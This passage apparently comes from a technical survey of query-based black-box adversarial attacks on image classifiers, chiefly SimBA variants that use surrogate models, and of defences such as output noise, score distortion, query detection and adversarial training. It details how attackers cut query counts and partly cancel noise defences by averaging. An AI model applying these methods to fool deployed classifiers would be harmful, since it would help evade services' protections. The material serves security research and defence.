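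SimBA++ runs SimBA+ but also tries transferred perturbations at regular intervals. For each one, the attacker follows the surrogate model's gradient for ten smoothed steps from the current image and submits the result to the attacked classifier. If the result helps, the attack continues from there.

Yang and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 images, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a high norm cap of 16.37. The table gives the mean number of queries in successful runs. Success rates were all between 97.8% and 100%. The version of SimBA in the table already blurs its pixel changes, so the difference between SimBA and SimBA+ comes from the surrogate alone.

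| Attack | Surrogate | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA with blurring | No | 875 | 874 | 423 |
| SimBA+ | Yes | 725 | 717 | 366 |
| SimBA++ | Yes | 296 | 187 | 166 |
| LeBA | Yes | 244 | 179 | 146 |
| Square Attack | No | 352 | 401 | 142 |

Choosing pixels with the surrogate saves 14% to 18% of the queries. The transferred perturbations save much more, even though they alone fooled these three networks on only 49% to 69% of pictures. A transferred perturbation can finish the attack almost at once, and if it fails, SimBA+ can continue.

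LeBA, the last of Yang and colleagues' attacks, also trains the surrogate during the run. Each SimBA+ trial shows how a known change Δ to the picture altered the score of the tracked label, from p to p′. LeBA adjusts the surrogate to reduce

(g·Δ − γ(log p′ − log p))²

where g is the gradient of the logarithm of the surrogate's own score for that label, and γ corrects for a difference in scale between the two networks. Rejected trials are as useful for this purpose as successful ones, so LeBA uses information that SimBA throws away. The saving over SimBA++ is 4% to 18%. Part of it carries over to new pictures: on another 1,000, the trained surrogate cut the mean for Inception v3 from 183 queries to 151.

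Square Attack uses no surrogate model, but it was about as efficient as LeBA on VGG-16 and beat SimBA+ on all three networks. A better search can therefore help more than a surrogate that only suggests which pixels to try.

### Directions from random mixtures of class scores

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, stopped using pixels and waves and took whole directions from the surrogate. Most random changes to a picture hardly affect a classifier's scores. To find changes that do, their method gives each of the surrogate's class scores a random weight between −1 and 1 and computes the gradient of the weighted sum:

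q = ∇(w·f(x)) / ‖∇(w·f(x))‖₂

Here f(x) is the surrogate's list of raw scores, w is the list of weights, and the division gives q a length of one. SimBA-ODS tries a step along q and then against it, as SimBA would. It then draws new weights and recomputes the gradient at the current picture, so it never runs out of directions.

With 1,000 categories, all these directions for a given picture lie in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions. By the same argument as for low-frequency waves, a typical direction in this space is steeper than a typical pixel direction if the space contains more than 0.7% of the squared length of the attacked classifier's gradient. The gradients of two networks trained on the same task can easily overlap this much. Tashiro and colleagues confirmed that networks with random weights do not work as surrogates.

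Tashiro et al. (2020) compared SimBA-ODS with SimBA-DCT on 300 ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 as the target. SimBA-ODS used four surrogate models, and both attacks used a step size of 0.2.

| Attack | Goal | Success rate | Mean queries | Median L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | Untargeted | 100% | 909 | 2.95 |
| SimBA-ODS | Untargeted | 100% | 242 | 1.40 |
| SimBA-DCT | Targeted | 97.0% | 7,114 | 7.00 |
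| SimBA-ODS | Targeted | 98.3% | 3,503 | 3.55 |

SimBA-ODS needs between a quarter and half as many queries as SimBA and makes smaller changes to the image. With the norm of the change capped at 5, it matched Square Attack's 99.7% success rate in untargeted attacks, using 237 queries on average instead of 647. In targeted attacks it used fewer queries than Square Attack but succeeded on only 90.3% of images, compared with 96.7% for Square Attack.

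These directions work better in ODS-RGF than in SimBA's loop. ODS-RGF combines ten of them into a gradient estimate before each step, and it needed 144 queries for untargeted attacks under the same cap. In targeted attacks, it succeeded on 99.0% of pictures with an average of 1,285 queries.

All four surrogates were trained on the same ImageNet photographs as the attacked network, and it is a strong assumption that a real attacker would have these. Tashiro and colleagues relaxed it in a test with the label-only Boundary Attack. They trained five small surrogates on 100 categories that did not include those of the attacked pictures. After 10,000 queries, the median norm of the perturbation was 0.98, compared with 0.57 for the fully trained surrogates and 4.30 without surrogates. Surrogates trained on different categories were therefore still very useful, at least for that attack.

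### Trying the surrogate's gradient first

A random mixture of class scores makes no use of the attacker's goal. In *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) argued that researchers had underestimated how often a surrogate's gradient points the right way. Their attack is called GFCS, for "Gradient First, Coimage Second". (The coimage is the space of directions to which the surrogate reacts, the same space from which SimBA-ODS draws.) It repeats the following steps until the label changes:

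1. Pick a surrogate and compute the gradient of the gap between the attacked classifier's current top two labels, as that surrogate scores them.
2. Test a step of length 2 along this gradient and, if that fails, a step against it. Keep the first one that narrows the gap on the attacked classifier.
3. If both fail, do the same with the next surrogate.
4. If every surrogate's gradient has failed at the current picture, try SimBA-ODS directions until one works. Then return to the surrogates' gradients.

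Whenever a step would take the perturbation over the norm cap, GFCS shrinks the perturbation to the cap and continues. Lord and colleagues argue that tests of SimBA should apply a cap in the same way, which can easily be added, instead of counting perturbations that exceed it as failures afterwards, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did.

With ResNet-152 as its only surrogate, GFCS needed a median of 6 queries against VGG-16, 4 against ResNet-50 and 18 against Inception v3. It succeeded on at least 98.6% of the 2,000 pictures for each network. With four other surrogates, the median for Inception v3 fell to 9.

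The random mixtures matter for the hard pictures. Without them, the success rates with one surrogate dropped to 58.6%, 75.9% and 38.3%. With four surrogates, the gradients alone succeeded much more often, reaching 80.2% even on Inception v3, because one surrogate can help where another has failed. In targeted attacks, more than half of the pictures needed the random mixtures at some point.

Lord and colleagues present the result as evidence that different networks trained on the same task learn similar functions. They take no position on whether real attackers have both confidence scores and a good surrogate.

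### How much of the gain comes from longer steps?

Tashiro and colleagues had kept SimBA's usual step size of 0.2 for SimBA-ODS. Lord and colleagues raised it to 2 and changed nothing else. The table gives median queries with ResNet-152 as the surrogate:

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-ODS, step 0.2 | 117 | 91.5 | 275 |
| SimBA-ODS, step 2 | 15 | 11 | 36 |
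| GFCS, step 2 | 6 | 4 | 18 |

The longer step alone cut the median query count by a factor of about eight on every network and slightly raised the success rates. Switching to the surrogate's gradient then cut the median by a further factor of two to three. GFCS therefore shows a twentyfold improvement on VGG-16 over SimBA-ODS at its original step size, but most of that improvement comes from the longer step, not the better directions.

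Steeper directions let the attacker take longer steps. At a given step size, directions twice as steep halve the number of kept steps and shorten the perturbation by a factor of √2. Doubling the step size then brings the perturbation back to its original length and cuts the number of steps to a quarter of the original. For a perturbation of fixed length, the number of queries is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the slope.

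Tashiro and colleagues' untargeted results fit this reasoning well. At the same step size, SimBA-ODS reduced the median norm from 2.95 to 1.40. This implies that its directions were about 4.4 times as steep as low-frequency waves. The mean number of queries fell by a similar factor, 3.8. By this estimate, SimBA-ODS could have used steps of about 0.9 without exceeding SimBA-DCT's norm, and would then have needed about 55 queries instead of 242.

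Long steps are less useful to an attacker who wants the smallest possible change. A single step of 2 is longer than the median perturbation of SimBA-ODS at the smaller step size. Lord and colleagues could use such steps because they capped the perturbation's length at about 12.3 for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and 16.4 for Inception v3. When they repeated the test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with a cap of 5, GFCS still needed the fewest queries on easy pictures, but with one surrogate it failed slightly more often than some of the other attacks.

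Like SimBA-ODS, P-RGF had a poor default. This older attack, which also uses a surrogate, needed a median of 62 queries against ResNet-50 with its own settings and 16 with the settings of its successor, ODS-RGF. ODS-RGF itself needed a median of 33.

### Can one fixed basis beat cosine waves?

SimBA-ODS and GFCS compute new directions for every picture and after every step. An attacker could instead learn one good basis in advance and use it for all pictures. Lord and colleagues tested this idea with a SimBA variant called SimBA-PCA.

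Lord and colleagues first collected adversarial directions for a sample of pictures, using the gradients of randomly chosen class scores. They made these directions the columns of a matrix and computed its singular value decomposition, which yields perpendicular vectors ordered by how much of the collected directions each one accounts for. SimBA then used these vectors as its basis. For comparison, they built another basis in the same way from the pictures themselves, and also ran SimBA on pixels and on cosine waves in random order. All versions had the same norm cap.

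The basis learned from adversarial directions clearly beat both the pixel basis and the basis learned from pictures. The picture basis also beat the pixel basis, so directions in which photographs commonly vary are useful, but less so than directions to which networks are sensitive. The adversarial basis and cosine waves performed very similarly, with the waves sometimes slightly better. GFCS was far more efficient than any of them.

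Lord and colleagues infer that cosine waves, with a well-chosen number of frequencies, appear to be the best SimBA can do with a single fixed basis. There is a good mathematical reason to take this seriously. If all the collected directions have length one, the first m vectors of the decomposition capture a larger average share of their squared length than any other set of m perpendicular vectors. For a basis of a given size, this share determines how steep a typical step is. The learned basis only matched the cosine waves, even though it is the best possible basis for the sample by that measure.

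However, the guarantee covers only the sample. A picture has 150,528 colour values, and estimating thousands of useful directions in such a large space takes many sample pictures. Cosine waves need none, so the tie could mean that the waves are nearly optimal or that the learned basis was poorly estimated. Adding sample pictures until the results stopped improving would help show which explanation is right.

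The basis with the largest average share may also not be the best one for SimBA. SimBA takes steps of equal length, which suits a basis whose slopes are all similar, but the decomposition puts as much as possible into the first few vectors. The best step size may also differ between bases, and the tenfold change to SimBA-ODS showed how much step size can matter.

In their main experiments, Lord and colleagues attacked only convolutional networks. The tie between the learned basis and low-frequency waves is good evidence that a better fixed basis would help little on ordinary convolutional networks, but it does not establish a general limit. Vision transformers appear to be more sensitive to middle and high frequencies, so a learned basis might beat low-frequency waves there. The tie also does not limit attacks that adapt during the run, since PPBA reduced the number of queries using cosine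 waves and no surrogate.

Lord and colleagues also argue that results like those of GFCS probably require a surrogate, because it can supply directions for the particular picture. EigenBA, an attack introduced by Zhou, Cui and colleagues in *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models*, gives some independent support. It uses only the surrogate's internal representation, the list of numbers the surrogate computes just before assigning labels. The attack finds the perpendicular directions along which a small change to the picture alters this representation most, applies SimBA's plus-or-minus rule to them in order, and then recomputes them for the altered picture.

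With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, successful EigenBA runs needed 383 queries on average, compared with 804 for SimBA-DCT and 1,322 for the pixel version. The success rates were almost equal. Some of the reduction in queries came from EigenBA's larger perturbations, which had a mean norm of 3.62, compared with 3.10 for SimBA-DCT. By the usual relation between step size and norm, shortening EigenBA's steps to match SimBA-DCT's norm would raise its average to about 520 queries, still a third fewer than SimBA-DCT.

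EigenBA kept some of its advantage when its surrogate was trained on different images and labels from those used to train the target network. Against a network trained on 1,000 categories not in ImageNet, EigenBA used an average of 861 queries, compared with 1,068 for SimBA-DCT. These averages include failed attacks, and the two methods' perturbations had nearly equal norms.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how good the surrogate has to be. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network using a copy of it as the surrogate, with a random share of the copy's weights set to zero. With 70% of the weights intact, EigenBA needed 195 queries on average, while SimBA-DCT, which uses no surrogate, needed 440. With 60% intact, EigenBA needed 382 queries, and its perturbations were about a third longer than SimBA-DCT's. With 50% intact, it needed 700 queries and failed on 8% of pictures, so SimBA-DCT would have been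 the better choice.

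## Which defences disturb SimBA, and how?

SimBA keeps a step only if it lowers the true-class score, and the change in score is usually tiny. A defender can therefore disturb the attack by making the returned scores slightly unreliable, without changing the classifier. Other defences withhold the scores, check for long runs of similar queries, or retrain the classifier so that small changes to a picture affect its output less.

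### How noise misleads the comparison

Suppose a trial step changes the true-class score by Δ, and the service adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every score it returns. SimBA then sees the difference Δ + e₁ − e₀, where e₁ is the noise in the new score and e₀ the noise in the recorded one. The variances of the two noise terms add up, so e₁ − e₀ has a standard deviation of √2σ. SimBA decides wrongly when this noise reverses the sign of the difference, which happens with probability

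Φ(−|Δ|/(√2σ))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

An untargeted SimBA-DCT run against ResNet-50 keeps about 234 steps. If these steps lower the true-class score from 0.9 to 0.4, each lowers it by about 0.002 on average. When the noise in each score has standard deviation σ = 0.02, the noise in the difference between two scores has standard deviation √2σ, or 0.028. The chance of a wrong decision about a step is then Φ(−0.071), or 47%, which is close to random guessing. With σ = 0.001, the chance falls to 8%.

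Noise of 0.02 in the true-class score is realistic. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every colour value of CIFAR-10 images. This made the gap between the true-class score and the highest other score vary with a standard deviation of 0.04. If probability moves mainly between those two labels, the true-class score varies by about half as much, or 0.02.

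Δ is small because SimBA's steps are short. The effect of a longer step would be easier to distinguish from the noise, but the perturbation would also be larger.

Mistakes have lasting effects because SimBA never returns to a direction. Wrongly keeping a step raises the true-class score and permanently lengthens the perturbation, while wrongly rejecting one rules out that direction for the rest of the run.

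### Why a noisy run stalls

The formula compares two fresh readings, but SimBA compares each new reading with the lowest one it has recorded so far. Under noise, that recorded reading is soon unusually low by chance, and even good steps fail to produce a lower one.

If the readings were pure noise, the k-th reading would have a 1/k chance of being the lowest so far. SimBA would then keep about 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n steps in n queries, which is only 9.5 steps for 20,000 queries. With steps of 0.2, the perturbation would have a norm of about 0.62.

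Byun and colleagues' ImageNet results are close to those of the pure-noise calculation. With input noise of 0.01, SimBA-DCT's perturbations had mean norms of 0.56, 0.58 and 0.60 after 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 queries, compared with calculated values of 0.57, 0.59 and 0.62. So SimBA-DCT hardly changed the image, because it rejected nearly every step after the first few lucky readings.

Weaker noise can instead lengthen the perturbation, since SimBA still keeps many steps but more of them are mistakes. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) studies noise added directly to the scores. In one test, the pixel version's distortion per pixel rose from 1.48 × 10⁻⁴ without noise to 8.59 × 10⁻⁴ at σ = 10⁻⁵, then fell to 5.18 × 10⁻⁴ at σ = 0.1. Noise as small as 10⁻⁵ can matter because the score of a classifier that is almost certain of its answer barely changes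 at first, so Δ can start far below 0.002.

### Noise on inputs and features

Input noise changes every colour value at once, while a pixel step changes only one. To first order, noise of standard deviation ν per colour value changes the score about ν√n/ε times as much as a typical pixel step does. For a 224 × 224 picture with ν = 0.01 and ε = 0.2, that ratio is 19, which gives a 49% chance of a wrong decision.

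Byun and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 250 pictures, with a norm cap of 5 and up to 20,000 queries:

| Input noise | Accuracy without attack | SimBA success | SimBA-DCT success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 74.4% | 95.2% |
| 0.001 | 76.1% | 50.4% | 68.4% |
| 0.01 | 75.5% | 10.0% | 10.4% |

Noise of 0.01 stopped most attacks and lowered accuracy for ordinary users by less than one percentage point. With noise of 0.001, SimBA-DCT did better than the pixel version, as expected from its steeper directions.

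An attacker who suspects noise can repeat each query and average the readings. Averaging M readings divides the noise by √M, so in the numerical case above the attacker would need about 330 readings per score to reduce the chance of a wrong decision to 10%. When Byun and colleagues let SimBA-DCT average ten readings per score, with ten times as many queries, its success rate rose only from 10.4% to 11.2%.

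Averaging helps the attacker more on small images. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tested SimBA against input noise of ν = 0.02, with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries. Averaging ten readings per score cut SimBA's failure rate from 65.0% to 39.6% on CIFAR-10, but only from 89.1% to 86.9% on ImageNet. The ratio ν√n/ε explains the difference. With steps of ε = 0.2, it is about 6 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for a 224 × 224 one.

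Qin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the chance that a defender's noise misleads a search attack. The bound grows with the ratio of the noise to the attacker's step. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, object that a defender needs a lower bound, since an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the noise misleads any attack.

In their main comparison, Qin and colleagues tuned both the step size and the number of readings in the attacker's favour. The table shows the results for SimBA against ResNet-50, with a norm cap of 5:

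| Defence | Accuracy without attack | SimBA success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 71.9% |
| Fine-tuning on noisy pictures | 74.7% | 88.8% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 73.0% | 38.8% |
| Fine-tuning and input noise of 0.05 | 71.2% | 23.8% |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 34.9% |
| Adversarial training and input noise of 0.05 | 58.2% | 4.7% |

SimBA succeeded far more often in this test than in Byun and colleagues' test, although the noise was twice as strong. The likely reason is that SimBA was tuned, so tests against its default settings probably overstate the protection. Fine-tuning the classifier on noisy pictures, on its own, made SimBA more successful. It helps the defender only by letting the classifier tolerate stronger noise.

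A defender can also add the noise to the network's intermediate features. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that this, too, reduces accuracy somewhat and that attackers can partly cancel the noise by averaging over repeated queries.

*Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) adds noise only where the classifier is unsure, which should affect few ordinary pictures because most get confident answers. However, it reports that SimBA is "surprisingly immune" to large noise near the decision boundary. One possible reason is that a SimBA run starts from a confident answer and receives exact scores until the picture is close to the boundary, where large noise may even change the label, as the attacker wants.

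The defence in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021) uses no randomness. It shifts each input slightly in the direction that makes the classifier more confident in its original prediction. The paper proves that SimBA needs more queries to reach a given precision against the defended classifier, but it measures precision by the size of the gradient, from which we can't tell when the label changes.

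### Scores that point the wrong way

A defender can also alter the scores to make helpful steps look unhelpful, rather than adding noise. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) does this by changing the gap between the two highest raw scores. It divides the possible gaps into intervals of length 6 and reverses the order within each interval. In the interval from 0 to 6, a true gap of 4 is reported as 2 and a true gap of 3.9 as 2.1, so the gap appears to grow when it has shrunk. A step towards the decision boundary therefore looks like a step away from it, unless it is long enough to reach the next interval. The highest score stays highest, so the label doesn't change.

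Chen and colleagues tested SimBA itself, with limits on the change to each colour value of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy of two wide residual networks before the attack and after 2,500 queries per picture:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | ImageNet, before | ImageNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 4.0% | 77.1% | 20.9% |
| Input noise | 91.1% | 64.3% | 75.3% | 63.3% |
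| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 75.9% | 66.3% | 47.6% |
| Reversed score gaps | 94.8% | 83.4% | 77.2% | 67.1% |

The method also adjusts the confidence scores to match how often the classifier is right. On ImageNet, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 5.4% to 4.3%, so the scores were no less reliable for ordinary users.

The distortion is predictable, so an attacker who knows about the reversal can allow for it. Chen and colleagues therefore also designed a smoother version, but two 2026 papers showed that adaptive attackers can overcome that version as well. One of them, *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), raised Square Attack's success rate against it from 45.8% to 81.4% on CIFAR-10.

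Their own defence multiplies all the raw scores by a positive random number m, drawn anew for each query. This preserves the order of the labels but changes the probabilities. If the toy animal classifier's true probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, m = 0.5 turns them into 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and m = 2 turns them into 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The cat probability can swing by 0.39 between two queries of the same picture, which would hide the 0.002 change from a SimBA step.

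Dashtbani and colleagues tested six score-based attacks, but not SimBA. The table shows success rates for three of them against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a limit of 0.05 per colour value and 10,000 queries:

| Attack | No defence | Input noise of 0.02 | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QL attack | 99.3% | 83.8% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| Bandits | 99.6% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
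| Square Attack | 100% | 75.5% | 59.6% | 48.5% |

The defence leaves accuracy unchanged but makes confidence scores less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and 4.5% with the wider one. With the wider range, m exceeds 10 in about 99% of queries, and the toy classifier would then report a cat score of almost exactly 1, which is close to returning only the label.

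Averaging also helps the attacker against random scaling, though less than against input noise. On CIFAR-10, averaging ten readings per score raised Square Attack's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% against the narrower range of random scaling, and from 56.8% to 82.7% against input noise of 0.01.

Dashed Line Defense, by Fu and colleagues, also alters the gap between the top two raw scores, but cuts each interval into thin slices. As the true gap grows, the reported gap rises within one slice and falls within the next, with a jump between slices. With their main settings, true gaps of 4.0, 3.9, 3.8 and 3.7 are reported as 0.60, 4.53, 0.66 and 4.39. An attacker who reaches the reported value of 0.60 gets stuck, because each small reduction in the true gap from there makes the reported gap larger.

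Fu and colleagues tested only Square Attack, not SimBA. They ran it in its ordinary form and in three adaptive forms, with 2,500 queries per picture and a limit of 0.05 per colour value. The table shows the accuracy that remained on 1,000 pictures a wide ResNet-50 had classified correctly:

| Defence | Ordinary attack | Most damaging of the four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 53.3% | 53.1% |
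| Reversed score gaps | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| Reversed score gaps, smooth version | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 60.9% |

The effect on SimBA may well be even stronger. For a randomised version of the defence, Fu and colleagues prove that an attack which keeps only apparent improvements becomes exponentially less likely to succeed as its steps get smaller, even with unlimited queries. If no step changes the gap by more than 0.5, the attack has at most a 1 in 2,048 chance of succeeding on a picture whose gap starts at 6 or more. SimBA's steps usually change the gap by much less than 0.5.

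The reported scores are less accurate, however. With two labels, a true gap of 4.0 corresponds to 98% confidence, but the reported gap of 0.60 corresponds to 65%. That would matter to anyone who uses the score to decide when a person should check the answer.

### Rounded scores and labels only

Rounding is simpler and does little harm to most users. If a service returns whole percentages, a typical drop of 0.002 in probability changes the output only when it crosses a rounding threshold. Just after a crossing, the next threshold is almost 0.01 away. SimBA rejects steps that produce no visible drop, so small drops don't add up, and a single step has to cover nearly the whole distance. Few directions are steep enough for that, since they would have to be about five times as steep as usual, so the run stalls.

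SimBA cannot run if the service returns only labels, because it needs scores to compare. The attacker can switch to a label-only attack, but Chen and colleagues say this takes thousands of queries where the best score-based attacks take dozens. Returning only labels also means that users lose the confidence scores that help them spot doubtful answers.

Altering the scores has no effect on label-only attacks, because the labels stay the same. Input noise does help against them. In Byun and colleagues' ImageNet test, noise of 0.01 cut HopSkipJump's success rate from 99.6% to 8.4%.

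### Detecting similar queries

A SimBA run's queries are also conspicuous because they are all near-copies of one picture, typically within a norm of about 4 of the original. In the same norm, two unrelated photographs whose colour values differ by around 0.3 are 116 apart.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes three ways to detect attacks from their queries. One system condenses each query into a short list of numbers and looks for similar queries from the same account. Blacklight compares hashes, which are short codes computed from each picture. Boundary detection flags accounts that send many pictures close to the decision boundary. It would probably flag SimBA later than a label-only attack, because SimBA starts well away from the boundary.

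Similarity checks can also flag innocent users, such as someone submitting successive stills from a security camera. The operator has to store and search past queries, and some attacks still get past Blacklight. Even so, detection complements noise, because an attacker who averages repeated readings to cancel the noise sends many more similar pictures.

### JPEG compression and reduced bit depth

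Some defences clean up the picture before classifying it. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo and colleagues tested two of these, compressing the picture as a JPEG at quality 75 and reducing each colour value to 3 bits, or eight levels. The ordinary Boundary Attack made no progress against either. Its low-frequency version got past both, reaching an average squared error of about 0.001 after 30,000 queries, even though the attacker did not know which transformation the defender had used.

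This evidence concerns the choice of basis but does not test SimBA, which has to detect the effect of one small step. With eight levels, neighbouring values are about 0.14 apart, so a pixel step of 0.2 survives the rounding, but most of a much fainter cosine step is lost. The pixel version of SimBA might therefore do better than SimBA-DCT against reduced bit depth.

### Hindering the search is not robustness

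Noise and altered scores make adversarial examples harder to find but don't remove them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't improve robustness against an attacker who has the model, or against examples built on a surrogate. Byun and colleagues tested a hybrid attack that combines queries with surrogate gradients. With input noise of 0.01, it succeeded on 61.2% of the ImageNet pictures, compared with 10.0% for SimBA.

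Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, so that fooling it takes a larger perturbation. This helps against attackers with or without access to the model, but it reduces accuracy much more. In Byun and colleagues' tests, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified only 57.9% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard one.

The trained network resists SimBA better than the paper's success rates suggest. The paper lists 27.6% for the pixel version and 36.0% for SimBA-DCT, both higher than the 10% achieved with noise. But its results for the hybrid attack imply that the network already misclassified about 26% of the test pictures before any attack, so the pixel version fooled it on only about 2% of the test pictures and SimBA-DCT on about 10%.

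A low success rate for SimBA can mean that the classifier is robust or that the search failed, as it did on the adversarially trained digit classifier that Square Attack broke. Testing with the model's gradients, or with examples transferred from a surrogate, helps to tell the two apart. Combining defences worked better than using either alone against Byun and colleagues' hybrid attack. Among pictures that were classified correctly before the attack, it succeeded on 59.6% with noise alone, 55.6% with adversarial training alone and 16.4% with both.
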